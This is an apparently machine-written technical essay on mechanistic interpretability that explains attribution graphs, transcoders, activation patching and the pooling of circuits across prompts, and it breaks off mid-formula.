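# From single-prompt attribution graphs to global circuits read from weights

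## What a circuit is, and what it means to claim one for every input

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It computes each prediction by multiplying and adding many learned numbers, called weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what those calculations do in terms a person can follow. They usually describe a circuit, which is a small part of the network together with an account of how that part produces some behaviour, such as adding two numbers or making a verb agree with its subject.

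Researchers can now trace in some detail how a model computed its answer to one prompt. Such a trace supports a local claim, which is about one input. Anyone who wants to rely on a model usually needs a global claim, which describes a mechanism that holds for every input in a stated domain. For example, a developer who knows why a model refused one harmful request does not yet know whether the same mechanism will produce the next refusal. To get from local claims to global ones, researchers have tried combining many traces, reading connections directly from the weights, building models whose weights are easier to read, and decomposing the weight matrices.

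### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, called the residual stream at each token's position. The residual stream starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that represents the token, and each layer adds its output to it. At any depth, it is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but carries information between layers.

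Two types of layer alternate. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one position to another. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It computes many neurons, each a weighted sum passed through a nonlinear function, and adds the result back to the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

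*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an invented example that uses all of these parts. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in a later MLP layer responds to the mixture of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Unlike in real circuits, nothing else in the model matters for this completion.

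### Features and superposition

A feature is a direction in a model's internal vectors, or a learned unit, that is active on a recognisable kind of input. Sometimes a single neuron is a feature. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle and others that respond to dog heads. They also found a single neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. One layer contained a dedicated car detector, but the next layer spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

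In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reproduced this in very small networks, for example by training a network to store five features in two dimensions. Suppose the five directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and each feature is read by projecting onto its direction. If one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81. Adding a small negative offset and then setting negative values to zero removes all four errors. But if two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, each reads only 0.19 before this correction, and the inactive feature between them reads 0.62. The scheme therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, so two are seldom active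 together.

Superposition makes single neurons poor building blocks for an explanation. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings. Most recent work therefore trains an auxiliary network to find features and describes the model in terms of those features.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

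An attention head does two separable things, and most of the difficulty with global claims about transformers comes from one of them. Write x_i for the residual stream at position i. A head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, and Elhage and colleagues showed in their 2021 framework that these matter only in two products:

W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

W_OV = W_O W_V

The QK circuit decides where the head looks. For a destination position i and a source position j, the head computes the score x_iᵀ W_QK x_j. A softmax function then turns the scores for all available sources into positive shares that add up to 1. These shares, A_ij, are the attention pattern. The OV circuit decides what the head copies from there. The head adds to the residual stream at position i the vector

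h_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

The split between the QK and OV circuits can cause errors. Suppose one head in a one-layer model helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep". Its OV circuit receives only "keep", so it raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay" in either case, which also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors.

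The formula for h_i also shows why researchers like to freeze attention. If they run the model once, record the attention pattern and hold it fixed, the head's output becomes a linear function of the residual stream, so its effects add up. But the recorded pattern A_ij is specific to that input, whereas the matrix W_OV is the same for every input. Explaining how A_ij changes between inputs is a separate problem with its own methods.

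### How the word "circuit" loosened

Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a part of the network made up of features and the weights that connect them, taken unchanged from the trained model. In InceptionV1, for example, each curve detector receives strong positive weights from simpler curve detectors of similar orientation, arranged along the curve, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation. A reader can see from these weights how the network detects curves. The researchers also set the weights by hand according to their explanation, and the resulting units behaved much like the originals. They thought that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

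The weights are the same for every input, and that definition doesn't refer to any particular image, so a circuit in the 2020 sense is already close to a global object.

Transformers made this harder to maintain, because attention patterns depend on the input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) notes that part of the literature relaxed the definition. "Circuit" now often means any subgraph of network components whose edges have been scored by attribution (estimating how much one component contributed to another) or by intervention (changing a component and observing the effect). *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical working definition, a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. It acknowledges that a circuit defined this way depends on the method used to find it. The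 nodes in these looser circuits are usually whole attention heads and MLP layers, and the scores come from chosen prompts. Readers of recent papers should check which sense of the word applies, because a circuit in the looser sense is not guaranteed to hold for inputs outside the test set.

### Activation patching

The standard intervention is activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. To study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", a researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, the values its components compute. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, but replaces the output of one component, such as an MLP layer, with the saved value. If the logit for "Paris" rises relative to the logit for "Rome", that component carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for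 every component shows which ones affect the prediction.

The direction of copying affects the result. The clean prompt shows the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. Noising puts corrupted values into the clean run to find which components are necessary to keep the behaviour. Denoising puts clean values into the corrupted run to find which are sufficient to restore it. In the "Nobel Peace" example, with random words as the corrupted prompt, noising picks out both word embeddings, the attention head and the neuron. Denoising picks out only the neuron, because restoring the head alone still leaves the word "Peace" corrupted. If two components can each produce the behaviour alone, denoising finds both and noising misses both. Real models contain such backups, including some heads that become active only when a researcher disables another head.

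A patching result also depends on the pair of prompts used. If "The Colosseum is in" is paired with an Italian sentence of the same meaning, the experiment locates the components that track language and may miss those that recall the city. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching finds components that distinguish the two people. It misses any component that only establishes that the answer is a country, since both prompts use it equally. Heimersheim and Nanda state the general limit: patching gives no evidence about behaviour outside the prompt distribution used.

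The choice of baseline, the value that replaces the original one, can also change the conclusion. Researchers may take this value from a second prompt, or they may use zero, an average over many inputs, or the value that results from adding random noise to the input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary, as nothing makes it a neutral state for a component. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) examined how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. When they corrupted the subject of the sentence with noise, they found a clear peak at the MLP layers around layer 16, but it hardly showed when they swapped in another subject. The noise peak was two to five times as high, regardless of how many adjacent layers they patched together. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swapping in similar tokens gave sharper results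 than noise.

Averaging over many prompts, as most automated methods do, can merge several mechanisms into one. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) extracted a circuit from GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 examples of subject-verb agreement ("the book on the table" needs a singular verb), written in different sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no edges, though circuits within a group shared many. Since nobody can list every template, Wu and colleagues doubt that a complete circuit for a task is attainable.

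However, circuits with different edges can still perform the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept a copying task fixed, varied only how common the words were, and extracted 75 circuits from five models. The circuits appeared specialised by word frequency, but in every model except the smallest, a core of edges common to most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance, and edges found for one band also helped on the others. As a control, they trained small models that did use different components for two rules, and their tests detected the difference. By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied analytic choices, including the baseline, metric, size threshold and random seed, and found that the resulting circuits disagreed in function too, with agreement barely above chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.0146, where 0 is chance).

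One experiment varied sentence wording, another word frequency and another analysis settings, so their results do not strictly contradict one another. I would not infer from edge overlap in any of them that circuits share a mechanism or have separate ones. The useful test is to run each circuit on the inputs that produced the others.

### What a global claim must fix

A global claim needs a domain, meaning the set of inputs it covers. Naming a task, such as "subject-verb agreement", doesn't define a domain until someone specifies which sentences count. The domain can be small, but it has to be explicit enough that another researcher could draw a new input from it and check the claim.

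It also needs units that keep their meaning across that domain. While using ordinary text examples to label features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues at first labelled a "6 plus 9" feature as "the sum ends in 5". Both labels fit a prompt such as 36+59, but only "the sum ends in 5" fits 37+58, where the final digits are 7 and 8.

The connections between units also need a definition. An edge may stand for a weight in the model, an average effect on some dataset, or the result of an intervention, and these can give different results. Anyone making the claim should also state whether one unit acts on another directly or through a third, because ordinary patching often cannot distinguish the two cases.

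Finally, the claim has to include the conditions under which each connection matters. A large weight between two features that are never active together doesn't affect the model's behaviour. A backup head matters only when the main head fails. A connection between two positions in the text operates only if some head attends from one to the other.

Addition shows the difference these requirements make. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "calc: 36+59=", then examined the same features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

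| | Local claim | Global claim |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The prompt "calc: 36+59=" | Every prompt "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99 |
| Units | Features active on this prompt, labelled by their role in it | Features described by their activity on all 10,000 prompts |
| Connections | How much the "6 plus 9" feature contributed to the "ends in 5" feature in this run | The fixed weight from "6 plus 9" to "ends in 5", beside those from "7 plus 8" and similar features |
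| Conditions | Already settled by the run: these features were active and the heads attended where they did | Which pairs of numbers activate each feature, and when heads bring both final digits to the "=" sign |

An experiment on 36+59 can support or refute the local claim. The global claim covers all 10,000 sums, so it would need revising if the model answered 76+19 correctly without using the "6 plus 9" feature. That result would not affect the local claim. The evidence for the global claim is also incomplete, because the fixed weights describe connections within a single position, here the "=" sign, and leave out how attention brings the digits there. In a 2025 review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare single-prompt graphs to "execution traces", because the graphs can show how a model computes 57+39 but not directly how it computes x+y.

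Complete global descriptions exist for very small models. For a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP layers, Elhage and colleagues multiplied out each head's two circuits into tables over pairs of tokens. These tables hold for any text. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single OV table has about 2.5 billion entries, which they concede is far too many for anyone to hold in their head. A global description therefore has to be readable as well as valid. Ameisen and colleagues include both requirements in their stated aim for the field, which is an object with "globally interpretable units connected by interpretable edges which are globally valid". They write that their own work "falls short by only offering a locally valid attribution graph", which shows how active features influenced each other and the output on one prompt.

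## Tracing the computation on one prompt

Recent tools for tracing a model's computation on a single prompt largely follow a procedure published in March 2025. Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder to imitate a model's MLP layers and replaced those layers with it. They then corrected this modified model to match the original on one prompt, calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later one, and deleted whatever had little influence on the output. The result is an attribution graph.

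An 18-layer research model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The attribution graph for this prompt has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On each path, features for the word activate features that promote its first letter at the right position in the acronym, and these raise the logit of "DAG".

### Training the transcoder

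Tracing a computation directly through an MLP layer is hard because its neurons are nonlinear, so the effect of one input depends on all the others. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* that researchers can only approximate connections through the layer, and only for small changes around the current input. Between two transcoder features, however, part of the connection stays constant across inputs. This constancy also motivated *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), which aimed to analyze MLP layers in a way that does not depend on the input.

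A standard transcoder imitates one MLP layer. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and adds to the reconstructed output of that MLP layer and every later one. The feature activations a^ℓ at layer ℓ, and the reconstruction ŷ^ℓ of the MLP output y^ℓ, are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k

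Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ. The encoder matrix W_enc^ℓ detects features, and the decoder matrix W_dec^{k→ℓ} holds the vectors that features in layer k add at layer ℓ. JumpReLU sets a value to zero if it is below a threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

Training minimises the sum of two terms:

Loss = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ · a_i^ℓ)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises each active feature i, but the penalty levels off as the activation grows, because tanh never exceeds 1. Switching off weak features therefore reduces the penalty more than weakening strong ones, so training leaves few features active at once. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty, and c sets how soon it levels off. The factor ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ is the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined into one. Without it, training could avoid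 the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors. Neither term rewards the transcoder for computing its outputs the way the MLP layers do.

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 30-million-feature CLT had 235 active features per token and an error of 21.7%. The team estimated that training a 2-million-feature CLT for the open model Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 chip, and a 5-million-feature CLT for the 9B version about 3,844 hours.

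### Building the local replacement model

The simplest way to use the transcoder is to substitute it for every MLP layer. Ameisen and colleagues call the result the replacement model. Errors build up in this model because those in early layers change the input to later layers. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on about 50% of test prompts. The prompts came from a public text collection, and the team removed easy cases by keeping only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, notes that even this result comes from a relatively small model.

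To study one prompt more closely, the researchers build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its internal values. They then fix every head's attention pattern and the normalisation denominators at their recorded values. The model divides the residual stream by these denominators before each layer to control its scale. Finally, at every layer and position, they add an error term equal to the MLP layer's real output minus the transcoder's reconstruction.

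After these corrections, every activation and logit matches the original exactly on that prompt. This doesn't show that the transcoder is good, because even an untrained one would match exactly, with the error terms supplying whatever it failed to reconstruct. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

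### Computing the edges

The graph has four types of node: token embeddings, active features, error terms and output logits. Because the researchers have frozen attention and normalisation, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold. A feature's preactivation, its value before the threshold, is therefore a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. Each edge is one of those contributions:

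A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

Here a_s is the activation of the source feature s, and w_{s→t} is the weight of its connection to the target t in the local replacement model. To find w_{s→t}, the researchers add up the contributions of all paths from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector that pass through no other feature. At each layer, a path either continues unchanged along the residual stream or goes through an attention head, which applies its OV matrix and its attention share. Each path has a fixed virtual weight, scaled by the prompt's attention shares and normalisation denominators.

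In practice, one backward pass from each target gives the contributions of all earlier nodes at once, without listing the paths. The pass blocks gradients at the attention patterns, the normalization denominators and the MLP outputs. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that this gives the exact direct effect of one feature on another, whereas earlier gradient-based methods estimated it. An effect that passes through a third feature appears as a path of two or more edges.

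The exactness is easy to check by adding up the contributions. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image-generating models, states that in its graphs, before pruning, the attributions sum exactly to the target's preactivation minus a constant bias term.

The same calculation shows why the edges change on the next prompt. Suppose a source feature has activation 3, and one attention head carries its output to a target feature at a later position. Multiplying the source's decoder vector, the head's OV matrix and the target's encoder vector gives an OV weight of 1.5, which is the same on every prompt. If the head gives the source position an attention share of 0.8, the edge is

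3 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 3.6

On another prompt, the source again has activation 3, but the head gives its position a share of only 0.05. The edge is now

3 × 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.225

The contribution is sixteen times smaller, though no weight has changed. If the target has no other inputs and needs a total of at least 1 to become active, it is active on the first prompt but not on the second, so the second graph contains neither the target nor the edge.

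### What the prompt fixes

Four ingredients of the graph come from the prompt and may differ on the next one:

- The attention patterns determine how much of each feature's output reaches other positions. The graph includes these amounts but does not explain them, which makes it nearly useless where attention does the important work.
- The normalisation denominators scale every edge. If the denominator on the path in the example doubled, the edge would fall from 3.6 to 1.8.
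- The active features, with their activations, are the only features in the graph. In the 18-layer model they are about 88 per token out of 10 million.
- The error terms fill the gap between the transcoder and the original MLP layers on this prompt. A new prompt needs new ones.

The researcher also chooses which outputs to explain. By default, the circuit-tracer library starts from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if a smaller set already makes up 95% of the probability.

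The encoder, decoder and OV matrices are the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also used these weights alone to study connections between features, which is a separate method with its own problems.

### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To find the important ones, the researchers first take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for its target, so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. The resulting matrix A contains the one-step influences, A² the two-step influences, and so on. The total influence over paths of every length is

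B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^-1 − I

where I is the identity matrix. Consider a small graph with a token W, an error node E, a feature F and one output. F receives 3 from W and 1 from E, and the output receives 6 from F and −2 from E. After normalisation, F takes 0.75 of its input from W and 0.25 from E, and the output takes 0.75 from F and 0.25 from E. W reaches the output only through F, so its influence is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56. E has a direct influence of 0.25 and another 0.19 through F, which makes 0.44. The negative edge counts as much as a positive one of the same size, so these scores measure how much a node matters but not whether it helps or hinders.

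The algorithm then ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top nodes that together account for about 80% of the total. Next it keeps the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This usually removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the number of edges by a factor of about 500. Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand. For another acronym prompt, a node threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, the default of 80% left 55, and 70% left 27. For long prompts, researchers may also limit the graph before pruning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, calculated inputs only for the 7,500 most influential features.

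A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so researchers group similar features into supernodes. On the "DAG" prompt, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the initial D matters for the acronym, so the team treated the three as one. They grouped features by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried worked every time. *ADAG* (2026) automates this step by clustering nodes according to their attributions and describing each cluster.

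Readers usually see only the simplified diagram, which comes after two rounds of selection. The full graph's edges are exact, but Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how much of the model's behaviour their hand-drawn diagrams explain. The diagrams often omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that detect a maths problem.

### Error nodes and suppressed features

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to an error node ends there. On some prompts this hides nearly all of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request, written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, for password-stealing software, and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace the refusal back to its source. The text was unlike the transcoder's training data, which probably explains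 the poor reconstruction. The same difficulty is likely in studies of other attacks, since attackers often use unusual text on purpose.

Suppressed features are missing for a different reason. Suppose a feature receives 4 from one source and −5 from another. Its preactivation is −1, so its activation is zero, and the graph has no node for it or edges to it. Yet the −5 may be the most important input on the prompt, because without it the feature would have been active. A graph does show negative edges to the nodes in it. In the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, basketball features have negative edges to the output "football".

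This gap affected the study of hallucination in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar names suppress them. When a question is about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so the graph cannot show that suppressing them allowed the model to answer. The researchers found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and examining features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. They thought of this comparison because they already suspected what was missing. Including every inactive feature would add tens of millions of nodes to the graph.

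### Tests against the original model

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features and tokens rather than errors, averaged over nodes with more weight on influential ones. The replacement score is the share of total influence on the output that traces back to tokens rather than errors. In the small graph above, completeness is 0.75 and replacement is 0.56. Replacement is lower because errors accumulate along a path.

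Ameisen and colleagues give completeness and replacement scores for one representative prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The scores were 0.80 and 0.61 with the 10-million-feature cross-layer transcoder, and 0.78 and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders that had the same total number of features. They found that switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders also improved the average scores over 260 prompts, more than anything else they tried.

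These scores describe the local replacement model, so they can't show that the original model works the same way. To test this, the researchers took the graphs for 20 prompts, set each feature to zero in turn in the original model, and recorded how later features responded. The Spearman correlation between a feature's influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both rank all the pairs in the same order.

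That is a good result, with two qualifications. The comparison used absolute values, so it did not test whether the graph got the direction of each effect right. The team also held attention patterns fixed, which makes a direct edge almost certain to pass because it follows from the arithmetic of the weights, so only the later, indirect effects test the graph.

In a more demanding experiment, the researchers compared the two models as wholes by making the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then measuring how closely the effects agreed. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. As the discrepancies compounded over further layers, the direction of the effects gradually became less accurate, and their size could become badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. The researchers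 suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators caused the errors in size.

Short links in a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long chains. The successful interventions in the case studies are also weaker evidence than they may appear. The researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values to change an output, and they usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect.

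### Whether the transcoder copies the mechanism

A transcoder can match the MLP layers' outputs and still compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues found a possible example with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The graph from per-layer transcoders contains a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaces with features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model builds up the signal over many layers, the CLT graph omits that process.

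The problem also occurs when the model's computation is known. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) used a toy model that computes logical functions in several steps. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reproduced the toy model's behaviour with sums of one-step circuits, so a short path in a CLT graph is poor evidence that the original model needs only one step.

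*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examines a more basic question, whether transcoder features correspond to anything in the model. In 13 open transcoders for models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, many features were near-copies of single MLP neurons. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the paper compares how the transcoder and the MLP layer respond to small changes in input. The similarity was about 0.3, and the neuron-like features alone accounted for all of it. The other features reached only about 0.05.

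When two transcoders with a million features each were trained identically except for their random starting values, only about 22,000 features from the first run reappeared in the second. That is close to 20,480, the total from counting each of the layer's neurons twice, once for positive activations and once for negative. If a feature depends on the random seed, a claim about its place in a graph may not hold after retraining.

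These measurements concern per-layer transcoders. For CLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski have only preliminary evidence from two small models that the more a feature relies on its cross-layer connections, the less it resembles a neuron. They also found cases where transcoders do better than neurons. For common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was active on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, whereas single neurons almost never were.

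Researchers can also build graphs from neurons instead of transcoder features. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did clearly worse on their measures, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated one of the Claude case studies with neurons on another model and obtained similar results. Researchers can check an important mechanism by tracing it with both neurons and transcoder features, or with two separately trained transcoders, and relying on the parts that agree.

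### An independent replication

The interpretability company Goodfire tested the procedure on a task that Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) had already studied in the small model GPT-2. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. The 2023 study had found neurons that promote years above the starting year and suppress those below it.

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features, an average of 79 of them active per token. The replacement model's top token was right 59% of the time, in line with the original results. The researchers made a graph for the 1711 prompt and selected the features that contributed most to the ten most likely answers. They then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years to see what each selected feature did.

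The graph led to relevant features without the laborious experiments of the earlier study. On further prompts, one of these features contributed only when the starting year was between 06 and 14, and another only when it was 11. An influential feature promoted large years regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 even after 90. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which has no obvious use in this task.

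Someone who read only the 1711 graph could easily have described several of these as general "greater than" features. Goodfire suggests that selecting features over many prompts might remove the irrelevant ones and give a cleaner circuit. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think the narrow features probably result from how sparse transcoders learn to represent a computation. They point to a similar mismatch in research on how models add numbers. Other researchers found that models represent numbers on a helix, while attribution graphs show tables of digit combinations.

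### Current tools

Anyone can now make these graphs for small open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the circuit-tracer library and a web interface on Neuronpedia where users can generate, label and share graphs. Hanna and colleagues tested the library on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

Training the transcoders used to be the main obstacle. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released open software for this and trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100 chips. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These scores are higher than those for the 18-layer model, but the models and prompts differ, so they don't show that the newer transcoders are better. Lindsey and colleagues found that training GPT-2 transcoders further to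 match the model's outputs brought the outputs closer but lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705.

CLT-Forge still freezes attention. By 2026, Neuronpedia also offered graphs from the research group OpenMOSS that trace attention.

### What one graph licenses

The attribution graph alone is enough to support the weakest claim about a prompt. For "calc: 36+59=", the graph gives the exact contribution of the "6 plus 9" feature to the "ends in 5" feature, but only in the local replacement model, a corrected copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

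Testing a claim about Claude itself requires an intervention. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final digit 6, the features that work out the last digit of the sum became weaker, those that estimate its size were mostly unaffected, and Claude answered 98 instead of 95. This supports the claim that on this prompt, Claude works out the last digit and the approximate size along separate paths, but it isn't enough to predict Claude's exact answers. When they suppressed the 9 instead, Claude answered 91. The answer would have been 92 if Claude had added the remaining digit to itself, as the 98 in the first experiment suggests. They kept attention fixed in these experiments, so the claim should include that condition.

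One graph cannot show that a feature played no part in an answer, because the feature may have been suppressed, affected the answer through attention, or been lost in an error term. A single graph also doesn't show how often a mechanism occurs. The best-known graph from the research on Claude 3.5 Haiku traces a rhyming couplet. Features for the rhyme word "rabbit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written the second line, which suggests that it planned the rhyme. In a sample of 25 poems, when the researchers inserted a different planned word at that point, the line ended with that word 70% of the time. But they found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined, and they could not tell whether the transcoder had missed the features in the other half or Claude had not planned those rhymes.

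*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) looked for the same mechanism in four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Changing features at the line break never redirected the rhyme. The intervention worked only at the end of the prompt, just before the rhyme word. Jacopin could not make attribution graphs with the available transcoders and found features another way, so the study may have missed planning features. According to Jacopin, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* did reproduce rhyme planning in Qwen3 models. It is reasonable to conclude from the couplet's graph and the interventions on it that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned this rhyme, but showing that language models generally plan their rhymes would need evidence from many poems and several models.

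## Combining graphs from many prompts

An attribution graph describes one prompt, so an obvious way to make a global claim is to combine graphs from many prompts. The researcher chooses the prompts, decides which nodes in different graphs count as the same node, pools the edges between them, groups features that do the same job, and tests the result on the model. The choices at each step can change the pooled graph even though the model stays the same.

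### Choosing the prompts

A pooled graph can only describe what its prompts have in common. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) presents a tool that pools graphs over rephrasings of a single fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Features that recur across the rephrasings probably relate to the fact rather than the wording. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) kept the wording of a question about state capitals and changed the city. Their prompts suit a claim about how the model looks up capitals. Neither set of prompts would support a claim about new cities in new wordings.

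Using a single template makes the later steps easier, because each position in the text has the same meaning on every prompt. But the pooled graph may then describe only that template, since circuits can differ between templates, as Wu and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement. Researchers can check for such differences by using several templates in equal numbers. The proportions matter because if 90 of 100 prompts rely on one mechanism, an average over all of them mostly describes that mechanism.

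Researchers usually keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly. This is reasonable, since a circuit for a behaviour can only be traced where the behaviour occurs, but the resulting claim doesn't cover what the model does when it fails. It also helps to set some prompts aside for the final test before looking at any graphs.

### Matching nodes by feature or by position

Graphs made with the same transcoder share one numbered list of features, so the simplest way to combine them is to match nodes by feature number and ignore their positions. *DifFRACT* merges positions this way within each graph, because readers usually want to know which feature takes part, not where. It merges them only after building the full graph. If a feature contributes 5 at one position and −5 at another, summing first would give zero and keep the feature out of the graph. Summing afterwards still gives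 an edge of zero, but the feature remains, with a record of where it was active.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measures how much ignoring position distorts a circuit. Its edges connect whole attention heads and MLP layers, but the same arithmetic applies to edges between features. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another sums to 0, so it ranks below an edge that scores 1 and 3. Summing can also rank an edge too high. An edge that scores 1.5 at both positions ranks above one that scores 2 and 0, although the second has the largest single effect.

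In GPT-2 small, the top 1% of edges ranked with the cancellation differed from the top 1% ranked without it in 17.1% of edges. Rankings made with the same rule on different subsets of the data differed in only 3.9%, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The figures for the opposite error were similar, at 17.5% and 3.6%.

Keeping positions apart is easy if all prompts have the same length. For other prompts, Haklay and colleagues use a schema, a list of labelled spans that every prompt contains. For example, the label "Subject" covers "war" in a sentence about how long a war lasted and the two-word "Black Plague" in another sentence. To score an edge between two spans, the method adds up the scores of all edges between their tokens and averages the sums over the prompts. Scores can still cancel within a span, but no longer across the whole text.

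On the task of continuing a range of years, the position-aware circuits matched the model about as well as position-blind ones while using orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction is automatic, because a position-blind circuit has to include each edge at every position. Schemas written by a language model worked about as well as schemas written by people, but in both cases the labels have to suit the model's computation. If two prompts mention the same people in opposite orders, "first name" and "person who receives the gift" pick out different tokens, and only one of these labels may correspond to something the model tracks.

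### Pooling the edges

Once the nodes match, each edge has one value per prompt, and the researcher has to summarize these values. The usual choice is the mean, which can hide large differences in how edges vary across prompts. For example, an edge with strength 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest has the same mean as an edge with strength 0.5 on all of them.

A power mean separates them. For an edge with values A_p on m prompts, it is

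M_ρ = ( (1/m) Σ_p |A_p|^ρ )^(1/ρ)

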